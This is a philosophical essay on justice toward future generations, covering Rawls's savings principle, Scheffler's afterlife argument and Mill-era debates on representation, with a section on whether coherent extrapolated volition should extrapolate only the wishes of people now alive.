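Overlap between generations can also give people a self-interested reason to provide for the future. Brandstedt discusses Joseph Heath's example of a pension scheme in which today's workers pay for today's retired people. The workers get nothing back from the people they support, but they don't have to be altruistic to contribute, because they expect the next generation of workers to support them. Brandstedt replies that this explains why people maintain an existing scheme, but gives them little reason to pay for something like cutting greenhouse gas emissions,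 where no such arrangement repays them.

### If everyone alive agrees to let the future go

Returning to natural resources in *On environmental justice, Part II*, Mazor (2022) argues that everyone, present and future, has their own claim to an equal share of rights to the natural world, though other moral aims can sometimes outweigh it. One of his examples shows what the indirect approach leaves out. The world contains only Al and Bea, who is born after Al has died. Each of them values a canyon's scenery at 2,000 gold nuggets. Al can mine the canyon for 1,500 nuggets, but this would destroy the view.

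If Al enjoys the view and then mines the canyon, he gets 3,500 and Bea gets nothing. If he mines it and leaves half the total to Bea in gold, each has 1,750. If he leaves the canyon alone, as Mazor's equal division requires, each has 2,000. But Al has no contemporaries, so if he can owe duties only to contemporaries, he may take the 3,500. It is strange that Bea's inheritance should depend on whether Al had contemporaries, although the case is artificial because real generations overlap.

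A more realistic problem is that people can waive their claims. In *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice* (2020), the Harvard philosopher Britta Clark describes a community with a 100-acre forest. The community votes, perhaps unanimously, to cut down one acre for a basketball factory. The next year it gives up another acre for a museum, and eventually only 50 acres are left. If everyone agreed each time, no voter was wronged. Clark contrasts this with a unanimous decision to stop funding space exploration and build basketball courts instead. Later people could start exploring space again, but they can't bring back a way of life once the places it needs are gone for good. Clark therefore wants to keep duties to future people distinct from duties to living people.

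Defenders of the indirect approach have a fairly good answer, which is that a vote is never unanimous among everyone alive. In Howarth's argument, the claims belong to infants, who can't waive them. By the time they are old enough to do so, there are new infants with claims. Even a unanimous vote in Ignace could not have released the town from what it owed the children too young to take part.

Mazor's manna argument is more open to this objection, since the ten frugal adults could forgive the eleventh. Hubin's parents might similarly waive the rule that protects them. Hubin could reply that his parties agreed to the rule without knowing who they were, so real people can't cancel it by a vote. But the rule exists to protect parents from a loss they would mind. If every parent in a society sincerely didn't mind, it is unclear who would be treated unjustly when people broke the rule.

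### Projects that need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that living people have a stake in the future even if they have no children. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people and their world after one's own death, and asks how people would react if they knew there would be no such afterlife. Brandstedt quotes his conjecture that they "would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities" and see no reason to go on with them.

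A researcher who expects a cancer treatment to take 50 years has little reason to continue if there will be no patients. Activists and the builders of large public works are in much the same position. Scheffler thinks the same is true of things people rarely think of as projects, such as keeping up a religion or a yearly festival, because valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he drew on such attachments to argue that people have reasons to care about the future that don't depend on a general duty of beneficence. On his view, a childless researcher may need there to be future strangers as much as a grandmother needs her grandchildren to flourish.

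Brandstedt applies the argument to Rawls, which Scheffler did not do. Rawls's parties want *primary goods*, which are useful whatever a person's aims in life. Rawls lists basic rights and liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Brandstedt adds a sixth, which he calls *sustainability of values*. A society provides it by ensuring that the things people value can continue over time.

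The parties don't know whether they will be monks or marine biologists, but either way they will probably want something to outlast them, so they agree to save. Brandstedt then argues that a real society that saved nothing would be unfair to its own members, because it would undermine commitments that make sense only if there is a future and would treat people as if they had no interests beyond their own lifespans.

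The structure resembles Hubin's insurance, with projects in place of children. This has two advantages, since people who dislike children can still have projects, and many projects have no natural stopping point after two generations. A historian, for example, may hope that people will still read Thucydides in a thousand years. Brandstedt also avoids giving the parties a special affection, since he changes only what they know about the people they represent.

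He does not work out how much they should save. The parties would have to weigh the sixth good against the other five, and a poor society might reasonably prefer income now to the survival of its festivals. English complained that Rawls's heads of families might save a great deal or very little, and sustainability of values does not settle the amount either.

### The hedonist

Brandstedt considers a man who values only his own pleasure and would not care if the world ended after his death, and compares him to the ancient philosopher Aristippus. Sustainability of values seems useless to this man, so it is hard to see how it could be a good that everyone wants.

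Brandstedt answers that behind the veil of ignorance, the hedonist doesn't know he is a hedonist. He knows only that sustainability of values is a primary good, so he agrees to save along with everybody else. As it stands, this answer assumes the point in dispute, since the hedonist is supposed to be a reason for not counting sustainability of values as a primary good. But Rawls did not require primary goods to be useful to everyone. Wealth is on his list because it is *normally* useful, even though a hermit has little use for it. If most people have commitments that reach beyond their own lives, a party behind the veil would be reckless to bet that she is the exception.

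How many people have such commitments is partly an empirical question. Brandstedt does not accept the most extreme form of Scheffler's argument, that nothing would matter without an afterlife. He thinks good wine and sunsets would still be worth enjoying. The more of life that resembles wine and sunsets, the less the parties would give up to insure the rest. Clark notes that a theory of justice that measured people's shares in basketballs would be unfair to those with no interest in basketball. Continuity over time is much more widely useful than basketballs, though probably less so than money.

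Once the veil of ignorance is lifted, the hedonist has to help provide for a future that he doesn't care about. This is no stranger than requiring an atheist to respect freedom of worship. He owes it to the people around him, whose lives would lose much of their point if he and others like him used everything up.

### Our projects or their welfare

A more troubling objection is that the argument protects what living people want to continue, but future people need to live well. The two often go together. Cancer research has no point unless it makes later people healthier, and a church can't last without members. But living people can also want to continue something that would make future lives worse, or not care about continuing something future people need.

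A small population in 2300 might keep laboratories, orchestras and churches going while most of its members are poor and often ill. It would be continuing many projects of people now alive. Some living people would still object, because their projects aimed to improve health or reduce poverty, but those who cared mainly about music would have got what they wanted.

Clark imagines the opposite case, a "Horrible World" with no rivers, forests or wild birds. Technology meets everyone's biological needs, the institutions are just, and people have plenty of other ways to spend their lives. Birdwatchers alive today could complain that their pursuit would die out, even though the inhabitants might be content. Clark thinks that leaving people such a world would be unjust because earlier people would have taken away the inhabitants' choice to watch birds. By contrast, a person today can still try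 to live as a samurai, however eccentric that may be, because someone can make the swords.

Clark's and Brandstedt's reasons both support protecting the forests, but they support different choices when later people simply lose interest. Clark follows the liberal tradition in expecting some ways of life to fade as people find others they prefer. Suppose a town can leave its descendants either an endowment restricted to opera or the same sum to spend as they like. Opera lovers now alive have a stake in the restriction, but a representative of the descendants would almost certainly ask for the unrestricted money.

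Brandstedt answers the charge of conservatism by saying that sustainability of values gives people reasons to preserve the values underlying their practices, but not necessarily any particular culture or tradition. Parties who don't know whether they love opera would have no reason to favor it, so they might well leave the unrestricted money. But this answer makes the living person's stake harder to recognize. A devout Catholic wants the Catholic Church to survive, and it would be little comfort to her that people in 2300 will value some tradition as much as she values hers.

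## Extrapolating the wishes of everyone now alive

Arbital recommends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only for builders who know how to make an AI pursue a complicated goal reliably, and preferably for their second very advanced AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate dangers. An AI that pursued CEV could shape conditions for everyone born after its builders switched it on, but it would extrapolate the wishes only of people alive at that moment.

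### From one person's wishes to humanity's

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. As in the lemonade example, Fred's decision (box A) differs from his *volition*, which is what he would want if he knew the facts (box B).

On harder questions, the AI would need a detailed model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain. It would also have to consider what kind of person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred is acting from hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. It also finds that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. It concludes that killing Steve is not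 part of Fred's volition.

The AI's results become less reliable the further it extrapolates. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now. Fred would agree to box B at once, but at a great distance he might find his extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

The AI would extrapolate everyone together, because people change their minds partly by talking to one another. It wouldn't need to predict each person exactly. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, it is 99 percent confident that 78 to 82 percent of the population would agree with some proposition.

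The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky chose the billions of people now alive, but only as a starting point, since the AI would also work out what procedure these people would want in place of CEV. For example, he left the extrapolated majority to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens in the next round. The same majority could add future people to the base.

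### Six billion people and the octillions after them

Yudkowsky discusses infants, people with Alzheimer's disease and people with brain damage, but he doesn't ask whether the unborn belong in the base. He did value them, and wrote that the future might hold trillions or even octillions of lives, which might seem to matter far more than the six billion people then alive. He answered that "we six billion carry the seed complexity", and that at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to the living.

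He doesn't explain the phrase, but it fits his view that human values have hundreds of components, which an AI could find only by looking at human minds. That is a good reason to study living people but a weaker reason to let them decide, because being a source of information doesn't necessarily give someone authority. For example, a cook may have to learn the family recipes from her grandmother, but that doesn't entitle the grandmother to choose what the family eats.

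A more practical reason is that an unborn person has no brain to model. The AI could try to predict who will be born, but its own actions would largely determine who is. Yudkowsky noticed a similar circularity in CEV, which he wanted to look ahead for threats to things that people will predictably value, even though its output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still looking for an order of calculation that avoided an infinite regress. Brandstedt and Mogensen raised the same difficulty about Rawls's general assembly, whose membership would depend on its own decisions. Extrapolating only from living people avoids this circularity, because they exist whatever the AI does.

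Later generations do play one part in the case for CEV. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who had to program such an AI. If they had simply entered their own values, they might have condemned all their descendants to seek glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolation is supposed to correct mistakes they couldn't yet recognize. The page adds that if our descendants would predictably want something else in a million years, "we ought to take that into account too."

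This comes close to giving descendants a say, but it doesn't include them among the people whose wishes are extrapolated. Arbital rejects the simpler plan of asking what civilization will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would influence the answer. Even without that influence, people might by then have damaged their own minds while trying to improve them. A later opinion therefore counts as progress only if living people would reach it through the right kinds of change, such as learning new facts or hearing more arguments. Suppose people in 2300 love a kind of music that nobody alive today would come to enjoy, however much they learned. Their taste would count only if living people, once extrapolated, wanted their descendants to have whatever music those descendants liked.

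Yudkowsky worried about giving the present too much control. When he considered letting the programmers inspect the result before committing to it, he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of American life in 2000, and he thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yet he also guessed that the system replacing CEV would have a built-in bill of rights, and that living people might make it binding forever, even if humanity later changed its mind. People born under a permanent bill of rights could not change it, whereas the Ignace contract runs out in about 150 years and the town council can at least ask for new terms.

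### Mammals, aliens and the dead

Arbital has separate headings on why the base leaves out mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, and dead humans, but none on future people. An advocate of CEV would presumably give the same reasons for leaving out future people, though some of those reasons apply to them much better than others do.

One argument for extrapolating only the wishes of living people is that they can correct the omission of others. If mammals should have a say, nearly everyone would come to think so after enough reflection, and the AI would act accordingly. If people would not come to think so, including mammals from the start would have locked in a mistake. Someone who wants future people to have a say could likewise leave the question to the extrapolation.

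But living people have a stake in whether future people are included, much as heirs have a stake in whether another claimant shares the estate. Heirs who knew every relevant fact might still prefer larger shares for themselves. Extrapolation removes ignorance and some kinds of self-deception, but it may not make people more generous.

Arbital also acknowledges that the people who build the AI could use this reason to justify extrapolating only themselves, since their own extrapolated wishes would be to include the rest of humanity if that were right. Arbital opposes this, so it needs another reason that excludes mammals without also excluding most living people.

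Another reason for exclusion is that outsiders' wishes might be horrifying. Extrapolated animals might choose to rule as emperors over other, suffering animals, and aliens might have values as strange to us as those of a parasitic wasp. Arbital concedes that this is less of a worry with dead humans. It is also a small worry with the next few generations, because living people and their children will raise them. People 10,000 years from now may be much stranger, especially if they redesign their own minds. But strangeness is weak evidence of error, because Yudkowsky was certain that even a very good future would include something that horrifies people today.

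Arbital also points out that animals and the dead cannot protest or withdraw political support if their wishes are left out. Future people can't obstruct the project either, although they may one day voice opinions about it.

### Present in the future

Yet some living people can't obstruct it either. Arbital keeps very young children in the base, as well as tribes that have never heard of AI and any cryonics patients whom future medicine could revive. (Cryonics is the freezing of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them.) It gives four reasons:

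- Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones.
- These people will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offense if the project left them out.
- "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary.

The argument from being present in the future applies just as well to people born later. Unless the AI greatly extends human life, a woman born in 2100 will probably see more of the next century than a man who is 90 when the AI starts. Frozen patients are a closer comparison, since their presence depends on somebody reviving them, much as a future child's depends on somebody conceiving her. The main difference is that a patient already has a particular brain that the AI could examine.

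Relatives could take offense on behalf of the unborn too, as a pregnant woman might if her child was born a week too late to be included. A simple boundary has practical advantages, but it doesn't make a newborn's claim any stronger than that of a child born a week later. The comparison with the dead doesn't justify excluding the unborn either, because the unborn are not dead.

A place in the base may help an infant less than it seems to. Yudkowsky suspected that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old from her present mind alone, she might never want to become an ordinary human adult. He compared the likely result to an "autistic super-infant", and thought that most people's extrapolated wishes would be for her to grow up in the usual way. So the infant would still rely on other people's concern. An unborn person has no wishes yet for the AI to extrapolate, so she would need somebody to speak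 for her likely interests to benefit from a place in the base.

### Who pays for protection

Arbital's remaining reason is that people who care about outsiders can protect them with their own share of influence. It borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which members of an imaginary parliament can concentrate their influence on the decisions that matter most to them. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world that a superintelligent AI had made rich, so a small minority that strongly objected, such as vegans, should be able to prevent it.

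If the majority wanted something that hurt animals, the vegan would have to use some of her bargaining strength to stop it. Arbital calls this fair because the programmers have no particular reason to favor her over someone who doesn't care about animals.

Under the same rule, people who protect future people would give up influence over other questions. Suppose 100 people each have 10 points of influence, and reserving resources for people born after 2200 takes 150 points. If 20 people care enough to contribute equally, they can secure the reserve, but each has only 2.5 points left for everything else. The other 80 keep their 10 points and have more say than before over all other questions. If only 10 people care, they can't secure the reserve even if they use all their points. Whether the reserve would support a million future people or a billion doesn't change these results, unless the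 larger number makes someone willing to contribute more.

If future people had seats, they would bring their own points. Without those points, the protectors are in much the same position as the frugal adults in Mazor's manna example, who each have to give up more because one adult has eaten the newcomers' share. Mazor thinks the frugal adults can complain of injustice, but under Arbital's rule the protectors have no complaint, because concern for future people is just one of the things they want.

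Protecting future people would also require the living to give up more than protecting animals would, if the living wanted the resources future people would need. One commenter on the Arbital page grants that an AI might create enough wealth to satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also have wishes for the world as a whole, and the commenter thinks these will conflict because fulfilling any of them takes resources.

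Under some bargaining rules, concern for others can be a liability. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original version of the parliament, in which one randomly selected member decides everything if negotiations fail. Suppose that 1 percent of the members sincerely want later generations to suffer, that everyone else wants them to flourish, and that resources spent on tormenting people do 100 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. If negotiations fail, the outcome is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other members, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 percent all the resources in return for a promise not to torment anyone, but only because they care about the victims. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this fallback, and a different one might avoid the problem.

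Indifference could be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky imagined in 2004 that a selfish majority might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent, conscious beings and torture them. None of the six billion voters would suffer, and only those who cared about fairness would object. The victims would not exist until after the vote. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and was reluctant to rule it out in advance, though Arbital later described a check by the project's contributors and a fallback. The contributors are also living people, so the victims would still depend on the concern of people alive before them.

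### "Tyrannies of the present"

In a 2023 post in *evhub's shortform*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger found it unsatisfying to extrapolate the wishes of only living people. He worried about "tyrannies of the present", in which living people adopt policies that are radically unjust to future people, or even to people who might have lived but never will. He did not think the question mattered much for current work on AI safety, and preferred to leave it to future people and, above all, future AIs.

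His objection starts from Yudkowsky's own aim of giving people no motive to fight over how the AI begins. If the base consists of whoever is alive on a certain day, people have a reason to prolong the lives of those who share their values and to let others die. A group could also increase its share of the base by having more children before the deadline. Inclusion also depends on luck, since the deadline excludes someone who died the day before and someone born the day after. Hubinger argues elsewhere in the same collection of posts that a plan for dividing resources after such an AI arrives should account for the incentives the plan creates beforehand.

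He suggested extrapolating in two stages. The AI would first extrapolate the wishes of living people solely to determine what should count as a human, and the answer would be a general description rather than a list of names. It would then extrapolate the wishes of everyone who fits that description and act on them. If the description did not mention dates, future people would be included, and killing an opponent would no longer remove him from the base.

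Hubinger acknowledged that ordinary CEV might arrive at the same arrangement if the living chose it, but he wanted to fix the procedure in advance so that nobody would gain by changing who is alive. The living would still write the description, though. Once extrapolated, they would know how much depended on it, and a selfish majority could restrict it to themselves. A description that covers every possible human also covers people with every possible set of wishes, so somebody has to decide how much weight each person should get in the second stage. One commenter worried that people from very odd alternative histories might outvote everyone who actually lives here.

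Several replies defended the original base. In the most direct, the commenter argued that living people already have wishes for past and future people, and that counting these should be enough to prevent radical injustice. The commenter admitted that this might not be perfectly fair but thought it good enough in the circumstances. Like every other version of indirect inclusion, this prediction assumes that living people's concern reaches far enough and is strong enough. It is also only a prediction that the worst outcomes would be avoided.

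The same commenter pointed out that people can already change who is alive through war and murder, and suggested using the wishes of everyone alive at one exact moment. This would keep the group from changing while the AI was calculating. But people would still have an incentive to change who is in the group unless the moment had passed before they learned of it, and in that case every child born after that moment would be excluded.

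Others wanted to leave more to the extrapolation. The AI could start with roughly everyone now alive, then expand or shrink the base according to their extrapolated wishes. They argued that fixing a special procedure in advance might make matters worse, because a powerful group that disliked it would have a reason to seize control first. A related reply was that people too selfish or thoughtless to choose a fair base would also get hundreds of other important choices wrong, so correcting this one would not be enough to produce a good outcome.

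That reply is persuasive if people are selfish in general. But people can be generous to their neighbors and still give no thought to anyone living a thousand years from now. They might get the other choices right and make a serious mistake only about whom to include, which is the mistake Hubinger's procedure is meant to prevent.

Another commenter was willing to accept a tyranny of the present, as long as living people would still want it after reflection. The commenter argued that if the Roman Empire had survived and taken over the world, its CEV should have depended on Roman ethics and the Roman population, even if we would dislike some of the results. This is close to the *sufficient entitlement* reading of indirect inclusion, on which future people are owed concern but not a say. It would not reassure someone who thinks future people are entitled to a say.

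The same limit appears in a plan about property in a different discussion on Hubinger's page. One participant thought it would not clearly be catastrophic to divide ownership of other galaxies equally among, for example, the humans alive in 2023, and then let them trade. A child born in 2024 would own only what someone gave or sold to her. A reply suggested that fierce competition might drive out the altruistic owners, leaving later people with fewer owners who cared about them.

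### Who has to cooperate

About ten years before Hubinger's post, a participant in an online discussion of CEV asked why the base should contain only present people and not future or past ones too. This is different from asking why *we* should value only present people, because anyone who asks that has already assumed that "we" are the ones whose preferences count.

One answer was that it hardly matters whose wishes the extrapolation starts from, because a powerful enough extrapolation should reach much the same result from modern humanity as from ancient Greece. In that case, including future people in the base would make little difference to them or to the living. If the results would differ, excluding future people matters and needs a defense.

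In later discussions, some supporters of CEV defended it on different grounds, saying that the base reflects who has to cooperate to get the AI built and implies nothing about who matters morally. On this view, each person would ideally like the AI to serve their own values alone, but since others want the same, the sensible course is to share control with those who could otherwise fight over it. Animals cannot fight over it, and anyone who cares about them can use their own share to protect them.

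Arbital makes a similar case when it calls "everyone alive" a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. Adding future people would make agreement harder, since the parties would have to decide how many to include, how to weigh them and who could speak for them. They might still be arguing when somebody built a much worse AI. On this view, the first agreement could leave out future people even if they matter morally as much as anyone else.

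Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to find terms that rivals could accept. He would take anyone's advice about whose wishes to extrapolate, but would delete the adviser's own name before reading it. Someone who wants to rule the world then has to recommend a general policy, and he will not want a stranger to rule it. This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance and has the same gap, because every adviser still knows that he is alive now. A policy of counting only the living therefore excludes none of the advisers, just as a rule of saving nothing for later generations took nothing from Rawls's contemporaries.

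The need for cooperation also makes it hard to explain why the base includes everyone now alive with equal weight. Infants and isolated tribes are included although they could not stop the project, and the people who could stop it get no extra weight. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would give each person just enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems a poor way to gain their cooperation. Participants in the later discussions expected real negotiations to involve a few powerful people and end in an improvised division. Defenders of equal shares replied that a simple rule is easier to agree on and to check, and that haggling over a complicated one could restart the race to build the AI first.

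The Arbital commenter doubts that any one rule stands out enough to end the argument. He imagines people who favor different rules, including a rich woman who wants influence to follow existing power and a traditionalist who wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived. Another, Evelyn, has many children and wants weight for people who would have existed in future generations. She could refuse to support the project unless her descendants were included, and if enough parents joined her, the builders might have to agree. Future people would then be in the base from the start, but only because enough living people cared about them to insist on it.

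## The case for representing future people in their own right

Suppose a grandmother pays her grandson's college fees because she is fond of him. She can stop if they quarrel, and she can agree to pay for a degree in medicine but not one in music. If his grandfather had instead left the same money in a trust for him and made her the trustee, the grandson might receive the same amount, but he would have a claim to it. She would have to spend it for his benefit even if she disliked him, and he could take her to court if she kept it.

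Philosophers who favor representing future people directly want them to have protection like that of a trust's beneficiaries, which doesn't depend on anyone's affection. Rawls's 1971 theory and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) both give living people this kind of protection, but leave people born later to rely on living people's fondness for them. A kind grandmother may well be more generous than a trustee, but her kindness might not last, and while it does, she decides how to express it.

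### Wives and children in 1820

People once used the argument from concern to deny votes to living adults. In an 1820 essay on government, the British philosopher James Mill argued that representative government works only if the voters share the interests of the whole community. On who could safely go without a vote, Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government* quotes him as saying that anyone whose interests are included in someone else's "may be struck off without inconvenience." He thought this applied to children because of their parents, and to women because almost all of them had interests involved in those of their fathers or husbands.

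Two Irish socialists, William Thompson and Anna Wheeler, answered James Mill in 1825 with a book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women*. Only Thompson's name is on the title page, but *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) credits the book to both of them. In an opening letter, Thompson told Wheeler that she had written a few of the pages herself and that the rest were their joint property.

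Mill argued that men need the vote because anyone with unchecked power over people will use it for his own benefit. Thompson objected that Mill could not believe this and also trust men with unchecked power over women. About half of humanity was under 21, and about half of the adults were women, so Mill was relying on a quarter of the human race to look after the other three quarters, even though he expected those men to plunder one another unless something stopped them.

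Rawls's first theory has a similar imbalance, because he relies on the veil of ignorance to protect the parties from one another but on affection to protect their descendants. His position is easier to defend than Mill's, since most people do treat their own children better than they treat strangers.

Thompson also objected to Mill's word "almost." Suppose the police found Mill with a dozen smugglers, and the judge sent all thirteen to a penal colony because almost all of them were guilty. Mill would protest, but he had used the same logic against women who had no husband or father to speak for them. Thompson estimated that these women made up between a sixth and a quarter of all adults.

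He did not think the other women were much safer. An adult daughter's interests were involved in her father's only in that a prosperous master tends to treat his whole household better, including the servants and the animals. She would benefit in this way even if she ranked no higher than the animals. Similarly, people born in 2100 will probably benefit if people now alive grow richer, but it doesn't follow that anyone will protect them when the two groups' interests conflict.

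Thompson also argued that a wife whose husband allowed her every pleasure he enjoyed would still be worse off than he was, because she enjoyed them by his permission and couldn't count on their continuing. This is close to the grandson's complaint, but it only partly applies to future people. A woman born in 2100 won't have to worry about whether the voters of 2024 will stay kind to her, as a wife in 1825 had to worry about her husband, because those voters will already have made their choices. She will still have to live with what they chose to do for her.

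### People who cannot speak for themselves

Thompson also asked whether a real identity of interest would justify taking the vote from either party. If a husband and wife wanted exactly the same things, she could vote for both as well as he could, so Mill needed a further reason to prefer the husband.

Future people can't vote, which is an obvious reason to rely on the living instead. Thompson accepted a similar reason in the case of children. He called the supposed identity of interest between children and parents a fiction, because if it were real, the law would not need to protect children from their parents. But he agreed that young children should not vote, since they could not yet use a vote for their own good or anyone else's.

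It matters why children are denied the vote. If parents really shared their children's interests, the children would need nobody else to speak for them. But if children are denied the vote because they can't use it, they may still need a guardian, and so may people not yet born.

A defender of indirect inclusion can reply that a guardian would also be a living person, so the unborn would still depend on the conscience of the living. This is true, and it makes the case for giving them a seat weaker than the case for giving women the vote, since women could then speak for themselves. But a guardian has only one job. A voter in Ignace may weigh her grandchildren's safety against the price of her house, and nobody can accuse her of misusing her vote. If her grandchildren's guardian did the same, she would be failing in her duty, and other people could criticize or replace her for it.

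In 1829, a hostile reviewer of Mill's essay asked why, if the kindness of husbands was enough to protect their wives, the kindness of kings was not enough to protect their subjects. He extended the argument to posterity because he thought Mill had confused the people now living with the human species. Even if votes for all men would be best for most people now living, Mill would still have to prove that each generation has the same interests as every later one. The reviewer compared each generation to an aristocracy, because it comes first and can take what it wants from later generations, much as nobles can from the people below them.

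He believed that rulers everywhere hold back partly from fear of resistance and partly from shame, and that husbands hold back because they want their wives' love and their neighbors' good opinion. These checks do little to protect future people. Nobody has to fear resistance from people who haven't been born, and most members of a generation that wastes its inheritance will be dead before its victims can complain. Living people can shame one another on behalf of future people, but only if some of them care enough.

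The reviewer, however, was arguing against giving the vote to poor men, who he feared would seize the property of the rich and leave their own grandchildren to suffer for it. He used the interests of unborn people, who could not contradict him, as a reason to deny living people a voice. Anyone who proposes a seat for future people has to guard against this, because the unborn can't disown a representative who is really pursuing his own politics.

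### What a family can hide

Susan Okin objected to Rawls's description of the parties as heads of families, arguing that they would have to be men and that wives "go completely unrepresented in the original position." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* defends Rawls on the grounds that he wrote of "heads" in the plural, which leaves room for both parents, and that no party behind the veil knows their own sex.

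But the worry doesn't depend entirely on the parties' sex. Someone who speaks for a family has to decide what is good for it, and its members may disagree. A farmer who wants his family to flourish might leave the whole farm to his eldest son to keep it in one piece. He may love his other children and believe that this is best for everyone, though they would have divided the land differently. If every head of family were like him, every child would have someone who cared about them, but most would inherit nothing.

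Okin also argued that Rawls assumed families were just, and that his principles did not secure equal justice for women and children because they did not apply inside the family. Rawls replied that women and children keep their basic rights at home, whatever the rest of the family wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left couples free to decide who looks after the children, but thought the law should entitle a wife who raises them to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. A wife could press such claims even against a husband who did not love her. Rawls therefore answered the complaint about living family members by giving them standing, and advocates of a seat want the same for members not yet born.

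The parties need adult powers of reasoning to choose principles, so they know that they are adults. Evers, in *Rawls and Children*, points out that this is an important fact about their place in society, and he doubts that children would consider this way of choosing principles fair. He adds that descendants may not accept their ancestors as spokesmen, even if the ancestors care about them.

Unborn people can't tell us whom they accept as a representative, but we can ask whether they would have good reason to object to one. A court would not normally let a woman act as a child's guardian in a dispute over money between the two of them. A head of family deciding how much to save has the same conflict of interest, because every dollar she sets aside for her grandchildren comes out of her own income.

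### A bomb in the park

A defender of Rawls might answer that the parties could care more. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, consider a very generous version of this answer. They borrow the philosopher R. M. Hare's idea of an *ideal sympathizer*, who treats other people's interests exactly as if they were her own. If each party feels this way about at least one person in the next generation, and the feeling passes down the family, a grandfather will protect his granddaughter for his son's sake.

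On this account, a man protects a future person because her suffering would hurt his son. Critics object that this is the wrong reason. It treats her only as a means to his son's welfare, whereas Rawls wanted a theory that treats people as free and equal persons who matter in themselves.

Arrhenius and Andersson illustrate this with a bomb in a park. If someone plants a bomb that kills several children today, some people will say this is wrong because it destroys welfare, and others because it violates the children's rights. If the bomb instead has a timer and kills several children some generations later, Arrhenius and Andersson think most people would condemn the act for the same reason they gave in the first case. They call this the *Same Reasons View*. Under this view, people may favor their friends and families, but the basic reason against killing a stranger doesn't depend on when she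 is born.

Heads of families can't accept the Same Reasons View. For them, the present children have rights as free and equal persons, while the later children have rights because their deaths would upset somebody whom somebody else cares about. The objection is especially awkward for Rawls's later theory, which justifies the design of the original position by appealing to beliefs that democratic citizens already share. If most citizens accept the Same Reasons View, the design conflicts with their beliefs. Arrhenius and Andersson offer no survey showing that they do, although it would be surprising if many people thought the timer made a moral difference.

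The objection is weaker against someone who claims only that concern for descendants gives the same result as representing future people in their own right, because heads of families who cared enough would forbid both bombs.

The American legal theorist Bruce Ackerman comes closer to giving future people a claim. In his theory, citizens must be able to justify what they own, in conversation, to anyone who challenges them. Children born next year will eventually become citizens and ask what happened to their share, so people now living have to prepare an answer. But they will never have to answer anyone born after they die.

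Arrhenius and Andersson consider a repair. Suppose that everyone is entitled to one grain of manna, that the next two generations will have 75,000 members each, and that the present generation leaves 100,000 grains. The next generation consumes 75,000 and can produce only 25,000 more, so it has 50,000 left for its 75,000 successors. Its members can complain that they could not take their own share and still justify themselves to their successors. The repair is much like Howarth's chain of obligation, and Arrhenius and Andersson think it fails in the same way as Rawls's solution, because the third generation counts only for the trouble it could cause the second.

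### An assembly of every generation

A general assembly of all generations would avoid these indirect routes. Rawls rejected it as too fantastic, but Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, finds it strange to reject it for that reason, since a meeting of everyone now alive is also a fantasy. He thinks a single person reasoning behind a veil of ignorance would be a better guide.

That person would give everyone what Hubin calls *virtual representation*. The phrase once stood for the doctrine that people without votes were represented by others who shared their interests. Thompson compared Mill's argument to that doctrine in 1825, when he considered it already discredited. Hubin's version differs because someone who might turn out to be the wife has a selfish reason to protect her, while the husband in Mill's argument knows he is the husband.

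Rawls's parties have to consider that they might be poor, but not that they might be unborn, because they know that they are all alive at the same time. Hubin's remedy is to take this knowledge away, so that each party would have to consider that she might belong to a later generation than the others. The result would be the same as in a general assembly, without anyone having to imagine a crowd of people from every century.

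Hubin nevertheless rejects the assembly, because he thinks it leads to a paradox. Rawls held that justice is possible only under certain conditions, which he called the *circumstances of justice*. One is that resources are scarce but not hopelessly so. If each person could survive only at another's expense, no fair terms would be possible. Some future generations may be in that situation, and Hubin doubts that the parties could agree on anything if they might belong to such a generation. Each would be tempted to hold out for an impossibly strict rule of saving, to improve her chance of belonging to a generation with enough resources.

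If the assembly admitted only the generations that will have enough, the right to take part in choosing a rule would depend partly on which rule was chosen. Whether a generation will have enough depends on how much earlier ones save, and that depends on the rule.

Suppose a society depends on 12 units of irreplaceable oil, and each generation needs at least 2 units for justice to be possible. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they agree on equal shares.

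| Generations in the assembly | Share they agree on | Generations the oil supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |

In every row, the rule supports exactly the generations that chose it. The assembly is therefore consistent whichever row the theorist starts from, even the top one, where a single generation uses up everything. To insist on the bottom row, she would need a reason to prefer six poor generations to three richer ones, and she can't get that reason from the assembly.

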